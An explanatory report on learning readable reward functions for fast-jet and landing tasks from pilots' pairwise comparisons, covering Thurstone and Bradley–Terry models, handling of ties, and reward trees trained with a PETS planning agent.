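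In response to a shortage of expert instructors, Hazui, Beppu and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to landing. Their method, described in *Aircraft Operation Support by Learning Expert Know-how*, published by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, learns from instrument readings and from the visual information that experts attend to as they fly. The team found that it could learn experts' landing skills, and designed a training system around the resulting models.

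Pilots judge the flare by eye, so it makes sense to include visual information. But engineers have to know which visual information to include, and tracking pilots' eyes would be a more reliable way to find out than asking them.

Demonstrations leave much of the reward function undetermined, because many rewards can explain the same flying. If a pilot always stays well above an altitude floor, the pilot may consider the floor absolute, or may never have had a reason to go near it. Even a reward of zero for everything fits the recordings, since it makes all flying equally good. Programs that learn from demonstrations therefore need extra assumptions to rule such rewards out. A comparison can give much more direct evidence of how much the floor matters, for example when a judge chooses between a flight that dips briefly below the floor to stay close to its target and one that stays above the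 floor but falls behind.

Demonstrators must also be able to fly the manoeuvre well. An instructor who no longer flies fast jets can still judge recorded flights, and many pilots can recognise better flying than they can produce.

### Asking for rules and choices

Some of what pilots know is easier to put into words. When an emergency forces an airliner to divert, the crew chooses an airport based on factors such as distance, weather, runway length and medical help. *Compact Preference Representation for Pilot Decision Recommendation* (Bernard, Méré and Nicolas, 2022) develops a language for stating preferences about diversions. It describes each airport by a list of qualities, such as good or poor weather, and a program uses the stated preferences to sort the candidates.

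A preference in this style might be: "If a passenger is seriously ill, choose an airport near a hospital over one that isn't, whatever facilities the airline has there." Without the final clause, the rule would apply only when the airline's facilities were the same at both airports, and the program couldn't choose between a well-equipped airport and one near a hospital. CP-theories, the framework that Bernard and colleagues adapted, can express both kinds of rule.

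A pilot can read a rule, object to it and correct it without looking at any data. Rules work better for an altitude floor than for smoothness, which somebody would have to define first.

A survey can collect pilots' choices without asking for the rules behind them. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* surveyed professional pilots online about where they would prefer to divert in various emergencies. The researchers expanded the answers into 7,140 labelled scenarios and trained three models to reproduce the labels. The most accurate model, at 86.34%, used if–then rules that each covered a rounded region of the possible situations. A neural network, whose reasoning is hard to inspect, reached 82.20%. The third model, whose rules were the easiest to read because they set upper and lower limits on each quantity, reached 78.33%.

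A set of rules beat the neural network, which is encouraging for readable reward functions, although using the simplest rules lowered the score by eight percentage points. But these figures don't show how often the models would agree with a pilot. The researchers labelled the expanded scenarios with a formula that combined survey scores with each new scenario's distance from an original one, so a model can do well partly by learning the formula. A better test would be to present pilots with new emergencies and compare their choices with the model's.

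A survey also limits pilots to the factors its designers thought to include. That may be acceptable for choosing an airport, where the important factors have names, but pilots need to see a landing to judge it.

### Comparing two flights

In a *pairwise comparison*, a pilot chooses which of two recorded flights they prefer. The pilot doesn't have to explain the choice, fly the manoeuvre or remember a fixed standard. Repeated comparisons produce a list of pairs with the preferred flight marked in each.

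Supporters of this method argue that comparing is easier than rating and that the answers vary less. This is plausible, because a pilot's idea of a 5 can drift over a long session, whereas a pilot shown two recordings together can judge one against the other. Cooper and Harper noticed that in quick or rudimentary simulations, pilots may trust their relative judgements but not their absolute ones. They suggested giving ratings from such tests the lowest of three grades of confidence. A recording on a screen is more rudimentary still, because the judge isn't at the controls. Cooper and Harper also thought that comparisons or comments could be better than ratings in some narrow studies, such as those of a single characteristic of an aircraft.

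These observations come from long experience with test pilots, not from an experiment in which the same pilots both rated and compared the same flights. Bewley and colleagues' experiments with programs as judges can't settle the claim either, because a program doesn't get tired or lose track of its standard. The evidence people usually cite for it comes from outside aviation.

Research on the NASA Task Load Index is less favourable to comparisons. On this questionnaire, people rate six aspects of a task's workload, including mental demand, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, they also compare the aspects in pairs to determine how much each counts towards the total. Bailey and colleagues report that later researchers found a simple average, which needs no comparisons, to be just as accurate. Choosing between "effort" and "frustration" is very different from choosing between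 two landings, so this is weak evidence about flying. Still, it suggests that researchers should check whether comparisons are worth the extra time.

A fairly simple experiment could test ratings directly against pairwise comparisons. Pilots would rate a set of recordings, compare them in pairs, and repeat both tasks some weeks later. Researchers could treat the higher-rated flight in each pair as the preferred one and count how often each method's preferences reversed between sessions. They would also need to time the pilots and decide how to count ties, since a ten-point scale can't give 30 flights different ratings.

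Even if comparisons prove more consistent, each one yields little information. If the judge can't declare a tie, an answer carries at most one bit, while a rating on a ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits. To rank 20 flights, a program may need at least 62 of the 190 possible comparisons, even if it chooses the pairs perfectly and the judge never makes a mistake. Learning a reward function doesn't require a complete ranking, because the program can also learn something about flights with similar features from an answer about one pair. But a comparison records only which of two landings was better, and a pilot who has just watched both closely knows more about them than that.

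A comparison also does not show whether either flight was acceptable. Suppose a pilot compares two of the sidestep landings, one 2,600 feet along the runway and the other 3,000 feet, and prefers the shorter. Both are well past the adequate limit of 2,250 feet, but the preference is recorded in the same way as one between two excellent landings.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. An agent in training mainly needs to know which way of flying is better, so a reward with no pass mark can still guide its learning. An instructor deciding whether a student may fly solo needs a pass mark. Researchers could supply one by choosing a recording that experienced instructors consider barely acceptable and having judges compare other flights with it. Or they could ask judges after each pair whether either flight was good enough.

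### Comparing groups of flights

One way to get more from each answer is to have people compare several recordings at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface built for this and tried on simulated robots. A circular chart shows all the recorded behaviours, with similar ones placed together. The user picks two groups from the chart, watches the videos, moves or removes any that don't belong, and chooses the better group.

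The program then turns that one answer into several pairwise preferences. If one group has five recordings and the other has eight, it draws eight pairs, enough for every recording to appear at least once. The researchers found that using all 40 possible pairs often led to agents that settled into mediocre behaviour and stopped improving.

In an evaluation with experts, the interface drew out 86.7% more preferences than standard pairwise comparison. One answer about two groups can produce several preferences, so people didn't necessarily make 86.7% more judgements. The researchers used the interface themselves to teach a one-legged robot a double backflip, producing 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes.

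To see whether the extra preferences lead to better agents, Kompatscher and colleagues ran a larger test with simulated judges on six tasks, training five agents per task with each method. The program selected pairs for one judge to compare and groups for another, while a third judge selected its own groups. In a further test, they kept the number of preferences equal across the methods.

| Simulated judge | Average number of preferences | Final return compared with pairs | Normalised return with equal numbers of preferences |
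|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs selected by the program | 400 | n/a | 0.582 |
| Groups selected by the program | 1,209 | 41.3% higher | −0.003 |
| Groups selected by the judge | 690 | 69.3% higher | 0.920 |

Only the 69.3% gain was statistically significant in the main test. With equal numbers of preferences, groups selected by the program did significantly worse than pairs, which suggests that their earlier advantage came from the number of preferences alone. Groups selected by the judge still did better than pairs, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.078).

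The judge that selected its own groups also had the advantage of access to every recording's true score, which it used to pick groups spread evenly from bad to good. A pilot would not have these scores and would have to find that range by watching the recordings.

Comparing groups may work better for robots than for aircraft. A robot that has fallen over looks different at a glance from one that is walking, whereas two approaches may differ only in a few small corrections. At 20 seconds per chase, watching two groups of eight one after another would take more than five minutes. The method also records preferences the pilot never expressed. The worst flight in the better group may be worse than the best flight in the other, yet the program can pair them and record the wrong winner. Removing outliers helps, but it requires the pilot to judge flights individually.

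### Using comparisons to check a written reward

Comparisons can also help engineers who write the reward by hand. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with a score that measures how well a reward function agrees with an expert's preferences. For each pair of recordings, a program checks whether the reward gives a higher return to the one the expert preferred. If there are no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. A reward that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. Scores range from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

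The study used Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning each watched 15 of these pairs and then set the eight weights of a reward function to match the expert's preferences. All eleven could see the returns their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the alignment score after every change.

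The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad. The average was 63% for the people who saw the score and 20% for those who didn't. The people with the score also reported about 30% less workload on the Task Load Index. Both differences were statistically significant, but the groups were so small that one more person's success or failure would have changed the results considerably. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points. If that error reflects the variation among the five people without the score, one of them must have designed a reward that worked almost every time, while the other four designed rewards that almost never did.

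The design suggests a practical division of labour, because the engineers didn't need the expert to explain any of the weights or understand the formula. However, Muslimani and colleagues didn't use pilots, and tuning by hand remained slow. People with the score still changed the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for those without it. The researchers then had a program learn the weights from the preferences instead.

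### Comparisons without a pilot

A language model can now answer the comparisons from a written description of what people want. In September, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested this method, which needs no recordings or human judges, on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for people with diabetes, and motorway driving.

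The method starts with a conversation between two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the outcome and the other a facilitator. They agree on a small set of features and write code to measure them. A program then generates pairs of outcomes by picking a total for each feature from a plausible range. In the lockdown task, one outcome might have few critically ill people under strict rules and the other more of them under looser rules. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier. A language model reads the written specification and chooses one outcome from each pair, and the program looks for feature weights that fit the model's choices. The program then picks another pair for which the weights that still fit give the most conflicting predictions.

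This produced better rewards than giving a language model the same specification and having it write the reward directly. When the model wrote the reward directly, even an extremely detailed description often worked no better than none. The comparisons therefore helped even though they added no information beyond what the model already had. The difficulty was turning that information into a formula, and a pilot who can explain a trade-off but doesn't know what number to put on it has a similar problem.

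The method can use only what people have written, either in the specification or in the model's training text. If a specification for the jet chase required smooth flying without defining "smooth", the language model could label thousands of pairs at little cost, but it would have to rely on the meaning of "smooth" in its training text.

Replacing the language model with a pilot wouldn't fully solve this, because the invented outcomes are only lists of totals, which may not distinguish a steady bank from a rocking one. To use the judgement that pilots can't put into words, researchers have to show them flights.

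## How do comparisons become scores?

To turn a pilot's preferences into scores, researchers assume that every landing has a hidden score and that the pilot usually, but not always, prefers the landing with the higher one. The pilot's inconsistency helps them estimate how far apart the scores are. If a pilot prefers one landing to another 19 times out of 20, the two probably differ more in quality than a pair for which the same pilot's choices split 11 to 9.

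### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked this idea out for things like handwriting samples and children's drawings. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people contradict themselves when they judge the same pair again. He supposed that a sample's apparent quality varies around a typical value from one viewing to the next, and that people prefer whichever sample looks better at that moment. For landings A and B, his law is:

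S_A − S_B = x_AB × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 r σ_A σ_B)

- S_A and S_B are the scores, meaning the typical apparent quality of each landing.
- σ_A and σ_B are standard deviations. They measure how much each landing's apparent quality varies between viewings.
- r is the correlation between the two variations in the same comparison. It is positive if a pilot in a generous mood sees both landings as better than usual, and negative if a fine landing makes the other look worse.
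- x_AB expresses how often A wins as a position on a bell curve. Winning 50% of the time gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

The full law has too many unknowns to solve, because every pair could have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the apparent quality of every landing varies by the same amount and the variations are unrelated. With that amount as the unit of measurement, the law becomes S_A − S_B = 1.414 × x_AB. A landing that wins 80% of its comparisons with another is then 1.19 units better.

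Case V can mislead when some flights are harder to judge consistently than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three samples, each varying in apparent quality one and a half times as much as the one before. People could prefer the second to the first and the third to the second equally often, 71% of the time, even though the gap in quality between the second and third was one and a half times as large as the gap between the first and second.

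### The Bradley–Terry model

Most work on learning rewards from preferences uses a slightly different formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. For two flights, it is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G_A − G_B)/β))

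P is the probability that the judge prefers A, G_A and G_B are the hidden scores, and e is the constant 2.718. The *temperature*, β, sets how often the judge errs. If one chase has a score 20 points higher than another, the judge's chance of preferring it depends on the temperature like this:

| Temperature | Chance of preferring the better flight |
|---|---|
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 73% |
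| 50 | 60% |

When the temperature β is very high, the judge chooses almost at random. A judge who never errs has β = 0, the setting Bewley and colleagues used for the simulated judges in their main experiments. Some papers define β inversely, so that a larger value means fewer errors.

Thurstone's model uses a bell curve where Bradley–Terry uses a logistic curve. The curves have very similar shapes, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results, so the choice is mostly one of convenience. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) used Thurstone's model for an earlier version of the reward tree. The method failed if a flight's win was recorded as certain, because x would be infinite, so Bewley and Lecue recorded each win as slightly less than certain. Bewley and colleagues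 later switched to Bradley–Terry, partly to avoid this adjustment.

### Predicting a comparison from two others

Suppose a pilot prefers landing A to landing B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B to landing C in 7 of 10. The odds are 8 to 2 that A beats B and 7 to 3 that B beats C. In the Bradley–Terry model, the natural logarithm of the odds equals the gap in scores divided by the temperature. With a temperature of 1:

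- The gap between A and B is ln(8/2) = 1.386.
- The gap between B and C is ln(7/3) = 0.847.
- The gap between A and C is the sum of the two, about 2.23.

Putting 2.23 into the formula gives a 90% chance that the pilot prefers A to C, although the pilot has never compared them. Thurstone's Case V gives 91%.

This prediction relies on a strong form of transitivity. Under ordinary transitivity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the odds to multiply, so odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C must give odds of 28 to 3 for A over C.

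Suppose the pilot then compares A with C and prefers A only 6 times out of 10. The ranking stays the same, since A still wins more often than it loses, but the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C no longer sum to the gap between A and C.

Chance could explain this mismatch, because each pair was compared only ten times. The scores that best fit all 30 answers predict that A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time and A beats C 73% of the time. Even if the model were exactly right, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in eight. With a hundred comparisons per pair and the same percentages, that probability would be about one in a million.

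The pilot's criterion may also have shifted. For example, a pilot might have compared A with B and B with C for accuracy, then later compared A with C for smoothness.

Or quality may have more than one dimension. Suppose A had the softest touchdown, C was closest to the centreline, and B was in between on both. The pilot might ignore a four-foot difference in distance from the centreline, and so prefer A to B and B to C for their softer touchdowns. But A and C differ by eight feet, which might be enough for the pilot to notice and prefer C. No single set of scores can describe these preferences exactly, however many answers the researchers collect.

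Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating all three pairs in a mixed order over several days. With enough answers, random variation would average out, and the mixed order would spread any shift in criterion evenly across the pairs. If the mismatch remained, a second dimension would be the more likely cause.

### What the scores leave undetermined

The scores have no natural zero, so a positive score doesn't mean that a flight was acceptable. Adding 100 to every flight's score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the predictions. Bewley and colleagues rescale their scores to a convenient spread and make them all positive or all negative, because they found that this made the final reward tree easier to read.

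The missing zero can also affect training. If judges compare only clips of equal length, adding 1 to the reward for every second doesn't change which clip scores higher. But an agent that controls when it lands can then get more reward by staying in the air. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports catastrophically poor learning in some simulated worlds when researchers left this constant unresolved.

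The unit of the scores depends on the assumed error rate. Doubling every score and the temperature gives the same predictions, so researchers usually set the temperature to 1 when they estimate scores. The estimated gap between A and B is then 1.39 for a pilot who prefers A 80% of the time and 2.94 for one who prefers it 95% of the time. The second pilot may see a bigger difference in quality or may simply be more careful, and researchers can't tell which from the scores.

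Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, given unlimited answers, a judge whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula reveals more about the reward than one who never errs. The error rate shows how much better one flight is than another, whereas error-free answers show only which is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact pattern of errors, which researchers have to assume.

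The comparisons must also link all the flights. If a pilot compares morning landings only with one another, and afternoon landings only with one another, researchers can add the same number to every afternoon score without changing the predictions for those comparisons. Bewley and Lecue prevented this by including a flight the judge had already seen in every pair after the first.

Such links fix the position of each flight only if the wins run in both directions. For any division of the flights into two groups, each group must contain a flight that has beaten one from the other. Otherwise the best-fitting scores are infinite. For example, if a landing has won every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) keeps the scores finite by adding a small penalty to the calculation.

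This problem always arises when the judge makes no errors, because the best flight never loses a comparison. In Bewley and colleagues' main experiments, the program stops adjusting the scores once a step improves the fit by less than 0.00001, and then rescales them. The order of the scores is informative, but the gaps between them depend partly on when the program stopped.

### When the judge can't tell

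Neither formula allows for a tie, and Thurstone explicitly excluded "equal" judgements. Pilots will still see pairs they can't rank, and researchers have several ways to handle them.

Forcing a choice is the simplest, but it distorts the scores. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analysed this with a 1967 extension of Bradley–Terry by Rao and Kupper. With a temperature of 1, it is:

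P(A preferred to B) = e^(G_A) / (e^(G_A) + θ e^(G_B))

θ sets how readily the judge declares a tie. At θ = 1 ties never happen and the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. At θ = 2, with the gap of 1.386 from the example, the judge prefers A 67% of the time, prefers B 11% of the time and can't decide in the remaining 22%. If the judge has to choose every time and guesses when undecided, A wins 78% of the time. Fitting Bradley–Terry to those choices would give an estimated gap of 1.25, about a tenth too small. Liu and colleagues proved that this kind of guessing always shrinks the estimated gaps. They tested the idea on text, with language models labelling the ties, so the size of the effect for pilots is unknown.

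The choice of tie formula also matters a little. In this example, A wins six times as often as B when the judge picks a winner, although the original odds were 4 to 1. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes an alternative by Davidson that keeps the odds at 4 to 1.

Other researchers keep the ordinary formula and change how they record the answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave people separate options for "equally good" and "unable to compare". They counted a tie as half a win for each clip, which pulls the two scores together, and left out the pairs people couldn't compare. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), a person compared simulated drone manoeuvres and could answer "I can't tell". The researchers discarded those pairs and showed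 new ones, so it took 1,064 comparisons to collect 1,000 labels, 76 of which were ties.

It makes sense to record "equally good" separately from "can't tell". A pilot who finds two landings equally good has given useful information about their scores, but one who couldn't see the runway clearly in the recording has not. Discarding every uncertain answer would throw out the useful ties too. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that simulated judges that could declare ties sometimes trained a four-legged robot better than those that always picked the higher-scoring clip.

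### From whole flights to single moments

A score for each recorded landing is no help with a new landing. For that, researchers need a reward function, R. They assume that a flight's hidden score is its return:

G_A = R(moment 1) + R(moment 2) + … + R(last moment)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses this sum to predict the judge's choices from any proposed reward function. A program can then adjust the reward function until the predictions fit the judge's actual choices. Christiano and colleagues did this directly with neural networks, using clips one or two seconds long. Bewley and colleagues first estimated a score for each whole flight and then divided it among the flight's moments.

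A *loss* measures how well a reward function fits, and is lower when the predictions are better. The usual loss is the *negative log-likelihood*. For each comparison, the program takes the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual choice and reverses the sign. It then adds up the results. A simpler loss, the *0–1 loss*, counts the comparisons in which the program gave the judge's choice a 50% chance or less.

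The two imagined attempts at the jet chase, one quick and one gentle, show the difference. Suppose a pilot prefers the gentle flight, and the temperature is 10:

| Weight on roll | Gentle flight's return minus quick flight's | Predicted chance of the pilot's choice | Negative log-likelihood | 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20 | 12% | 2.13 | 1 |
| 7.4 | −0.8 | 48% | 0.73 | 1 |
| 7.6 | 0.8 | 52% | 0.65 | 0 |
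| 10 | 20 | 88% | 0.13 | 0 |

The negative log-likelihood falls steadily as the weight rises, so a program can improve the weight in small steps. If it had only this one answer, it would keep raising the weight forever, but other pairs in which the pilot prefers the quicker flight would stop it. The 0–1 loss changes only at a weight of 7.5, so a small step usually leaves it unchanged and gives the program no guidance. This loss suits methods that try many separate alternatives and keep the best, such as choosing the next rule in a reward tree. It also ignores the sizes of the gaps, which helps when they are unreliable.

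The negative log-likelihood is more sensitive than the 0–1 loss to accidental answers. If the program gives an option a 0.1% chance of being chosen and the pilot chooses it by pressing the wrong button, that answer adds 6.9 to the loss, as much as ten comparisons in which the program gives each option a 50% chance. Under the 0–1 loss, it adds 1, like any other wrong prediction.

Even a perfect fit to the pilots' comparisons doesn't show which moments earned the reward. Skalse and colleagues showed that reward can sometimes be moved from one moment to another without changing how the returns of whole flights compare. A reward for lining up with the runway early could therefore appear later in the approach and fit the pilots' answers equally well.

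### What the formulas assume about the judge

The scores describe one judge with one stable scale. Thurstone's law applies first to a single person who judges each pair many times. Thurstone thought it reasonable to extend the law to a group whose members each judge every pair once, provided that prejudices about particular features don't split the group. If half the pilots in a squadron always prefer quick chases and the other half always prefer gentle ones, their pooled answers look like those of one pilot who can't tell the difference.

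Adding up rewards assumes that a good moment counts the same wherever it comes in the flight. Features can include changes from the previous second, so the reward function can penalise a jerk on the controls. But it can't penalise the same jerk more heavily at the end of the flight unless some feature marks how far the flight has progressed. Lee and colleagues included a simulated judge who gives more weight to the end of a clip, since people may remember that part best.

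The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the difference in scores, but a distracted pilot can press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their program gives each choice at least a 5% chance.

Some pairs are also easier to compare than others with the same difference in scores. If two approaches are nearly identical but one ends with a small bounce, almost any pilot would prefer the one without it. Two approaches flown in very different styles could differ by just as much in quality, yet the same pilot might not always choose the same one. Thurstone's full law can describe this through the correlation r, because the apparent quality of two similar flights tends to rise and fall together. Bradley–Terry has no such term, so a program using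 it would infer a large difference in quality from the pilot's consistent answers about the bounce.

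## How is a readable reward function built from comparisons?

A reward tree sorts each moment of a flight with yes-or-no questions about single features, such as "Is the altitude below 50?" Each answer leads either to another question or to a *leaf*, which assigns the same reward to every moment that reaches it.

Bewley and Lecue introduced the method. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues revised it for the fast-jet tasks. The 2023 study of aircraft handling uses the revised version. A program estimates a score for each flight, gives each leaf of the tree a reward, adds the questions that best explain the judge's preferences, and then removes those that contribute too little.

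The program scores the flights by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. It then rescales the scores so their standard deviation equals the average number of steps in a flight. In the 20-step chase, a flight one standard deviation better than another earns one more point per step. For landings, the program makes all the rewards negative so the agent can't gain by staying in the air.

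### A reward for each leaf

Suppose three 20-step flights have scores of 20, 10 and 4. The program assumes that each flight earned its score evenly, which gives 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 per step. If the flights spend 4, 2 and 3 steps in a particular leaf, the leaf's reward is the average over those nine steps:

(4 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2) / 9 = 5.6 / 9 ≈ 0.62

If the weakest flight had spent 12 steps in this leaf instead of 3, the leaf's reward would fall to 0.41. A leaf ends up with a high reward if good flights visit it often, and a low one if poor flights do. To score a new flight, the program finds the leaf for each moment and adds up the rewards.

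Spreading the credit evenly is a strong simplification. A pilot may have preferred a landing entirely because of its last three seconds, but the comparison doesn't record that. Bewley and Lecue defend even credit as the weakest assumption available when nobody knows which moments mattered. Even credit works if the errors average out. A clumsy moment in an excellent flight gets too much credit, but similar moments in poor flights get less, which lowers the average.

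The errors don't average out when something harmless or even bad regularly accompanies good performance. Bewley and Lecue found this with a simulated robot car that had to drive around obstacles to a goal. Successful cars often turned away from the goal at first to get past an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight towards the goal and got stuck. The resulting tree rewarded the car for facing away from its goal. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. If the best landings in a set of recordings all happened to start from a high altitude, a tree could reward altitude in the same way.

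Judges may also give extra weight to the most intense and final moments of a video, so Bewley and Lecue played the two videos side by side on a loop to reduce this bias. Looping doesn't help if a pilot is judging where the aircraft was heading when the recording stopped, because no part of the recording shows that.

Bewley and Lecue tried more elaborate ways to divide the credit. Fitting all the leaf rewards at once gave extreme values to leaves that only very good or very bad flights had visited, even if the visit lasted a single step. They also tried TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating video-game players from their teams' results, treating the leaves as players and the flights as teams. This gave plausible rewards but was too slow, because the calculation had to start again for every candidate question.

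### Growing the tree

The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every moment the same reward, so all flights of equal length tie and the program can't predict any preference. The program then tries splitting the leaf on every feature, at every midpoint between neighbouring values in the recordings. For each split, it recalculates the leaf rewards and counts how many preferences the new tree would get wrong. It keeps the split with the fewest errors.

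Suppose the three flights are A, B and C, with scores of 20, 10 and 4, and the judge preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. The program might consider these two questions:

| Question | Steps with the answer "yes" (A, B, C) | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" | Predicted returns (A, B, C) | Wrong preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the distance below 60? | 15, 10, 5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 12.7, 11.3, 10.0 | 0 |
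| Is the altitude above 50? | 18, 20, 14 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 11.5, 11.8, 10.7 | 1 |

The program adds the question about distance. The predicted returns are much closer together than the original scores because each leaf mixes moments from all three flights. However, the error count depends only on the order of the predicted returns.

With real data, one question is rarely enough, so the program keeps splitting leaves until no single question would reduce the errors or the tree has 100 leaves. The first rule can stop it too early, because some questions help only in combination. If a judge likes steep banks far from the target but dislikes them close to it, a question about bank may not help until the tree also has one about distance.

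Bewley and Lecue's original program chose questions that made the scores of the flights in each leaf as similar as possible. This is fast, but it can make the scores more similar without correcting any of the tree's mistaken preferences. Choosing questions by counting those mistakes directly led to better agents on all three fast-jet tasks. Bewley and colleagues also tried choosing questions by negative log-likelihood, but this was far slower and more prone to overfitting, where the tree fits chance patterns in the data.

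### Pruning it

The program then removes questions one at a time, each time the one whose removal does the least harm, until a single leaf remains. It chooses the tree from this sequence with the lowest total of errors plus a penalty of 0.005 per leaf. If errors are the fraction of preferences predicted wrongly, as in Bewley and colleagues' graphs, an extra leaf has to correct more than 5 preferences in 1,000 to be worth keeping. For example, a 17-leaf tree that gets 10% wrong would total 0.185 and beat a 30-leaf tree that gets 6% wrong, which would total 0.21.

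The penalty makes the tree easier to read and limits overfitting. Engineers choose its size by judgement, and Bewley and Lecue found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to that choice. A larger penalty could remove a rule that matters to pilots but affects few of the recorded comparisons, such as one about a rare and dangerous attitude near the ground.

### Flying, comparing and regrowing

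The recordings come from the agent itself. In Bewley and colleagues' main experiments, each run had 200 flights and 1,000 comparisons, and went through the following loop:

1. The agent flies one attempt, aiming for the highest return under the current tree.
2. The judge compares the new flight with about five earlier ones chosen at random.
3. The program re-estimates the scores of all the flights and grows a new tree from a single leaf.
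4. The agent flies again, using the new tree.

The program regrows the tree each time because extending the old one kept poor early questions in place. The questions still tend to stabilize, since each new flight adds only a little to the existing comparisons.

The loop lets the judge correct errors in the learned reward as they show up in the agent's behaviour. Bewley and Lecue saw this when one of them taught an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. When they stopped updating the reward after 100 attempts, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. They then spread the same number of comparisons over 190 attempts. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the agent landed gently. A pilot who judged only a fixed set of recordings would never see, or be able to object to, the behaviour the agent learned from the reward.

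The loop is practical only if the agent can adapt quickly to a new tree. Many agents learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward, and have to relearn this whenever the reward changes. Bewley and colleagues instead used PETS, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). A PETS agent learns to predict how the aircraft will move, and uses those predictions to plan. A new tree changes which movements are desirable but not how the aircraft responds to its controls, so the agent can still use what it has learned.

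Bewley and colleagues trained five neural networks to predict the aircraft's next state, using 100,000 steps of random flying. At each step of a flight, the agent generates 20 sequences of ten actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results with the reward tree. It then generates 20 more sequences that resemble the best five, and repeats this for ten rounds in total. It carries out only the first action of its plan before planning again.

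An agent that learned without a motion model needed about 50,000 flights instead of 200 to match these results on a formation-flying task. That took nine hours, compared with an hour or less for PETS, so a pilot acting as the judge would have spent most of the day waiting between comparisons.

Planning has its own weaknesses. The agent looks only ten steps ahead, or about ten seconds, so it can miss a later reward or penalty. Its predictions also depend on the quality of the training data. Random flying provided good enough data in this simplified simulator, but nobody could fly a real jet at random for the equivalent of 28 hours. When the agent flies badly, engineers have to check whether the tree rewarded the wrong thing or the motion model predicted the wrong outcome, which they can do because the two are separate.

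### Reading the 17-leaf tree

Bewley and colleagues examined one finished tree for the chase in detail. It is a favourable example, because they picked the most successful of ten runs and the judge was a program that never made mistakes. The tree has 17 leaves and includes all four features used in the hand-written reward behind the judge's answers.

The program correctly inferred the altitude limit from the comparisons. The tree splits at an altitude of 50 and gives a low reward below that.

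This low reward can be traced back to the judge's comparisons. The leaf for flying too low contains 30 steps from four flights, and its reward is the average of those flights' scores per step, weighted by how long each spent there. The scores came from comparisons, 49 of which set a flight that entered this leaf against one that entered the neighbouring leaf above the limit. In all 49, the judge preferred the flight that stayed out of the low leaf. The judge even preferred flights 43 and 56, which had low scores overall, to flights 21 and 47, which had gone too low.

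If a pilot thought this penalty was too harsh, an engineer could replay those pairs and ask whether the pilot still agreed with the answers. But the trace doesn't prove that altitude was the reason for those answers. With only four low flights, another fault they shared could explain the same 49 preferences. The researchers could check the tree here against the judge's formula, which wouldn't be possible with a pilot, who has none.

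Tracing also exposed a leaf whose reward was too high. The leaf contains a single step from flight 77, at which the pursuer was more than 73 units from its target. Flight 77 was the eighth best of the 200, and dividing credit evenly gave this poor step the same reward as every other step in the flight. No other flight had visited the leaf to lower the average.

The lowest distance in any of the tree's questions is 43.3, so none of them separates a pursuer at the ideal distance of 20 from one at 40. The hand-written reward deducts 20 points per step for that difference, more than it does for flying upside down. Even so, an agent trained on this tree scored slightly higher on the hand-written reward than agents trained on that reward directly. Bewley and colleagues suggest that an extra question may have helped. The tree penalises moving away from the target, which the hand-written formula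 doesn't do separately, and this may have guided the agent towards it.

This mistake would matter more in scoring trainees. A trainee who stayed steadily at 40 could get the same marks for distance as one who held the correct 20, and nothing in the explanation would show the error. Someone reading the tree could notice the gap only if they already knew that the distance should be 20.

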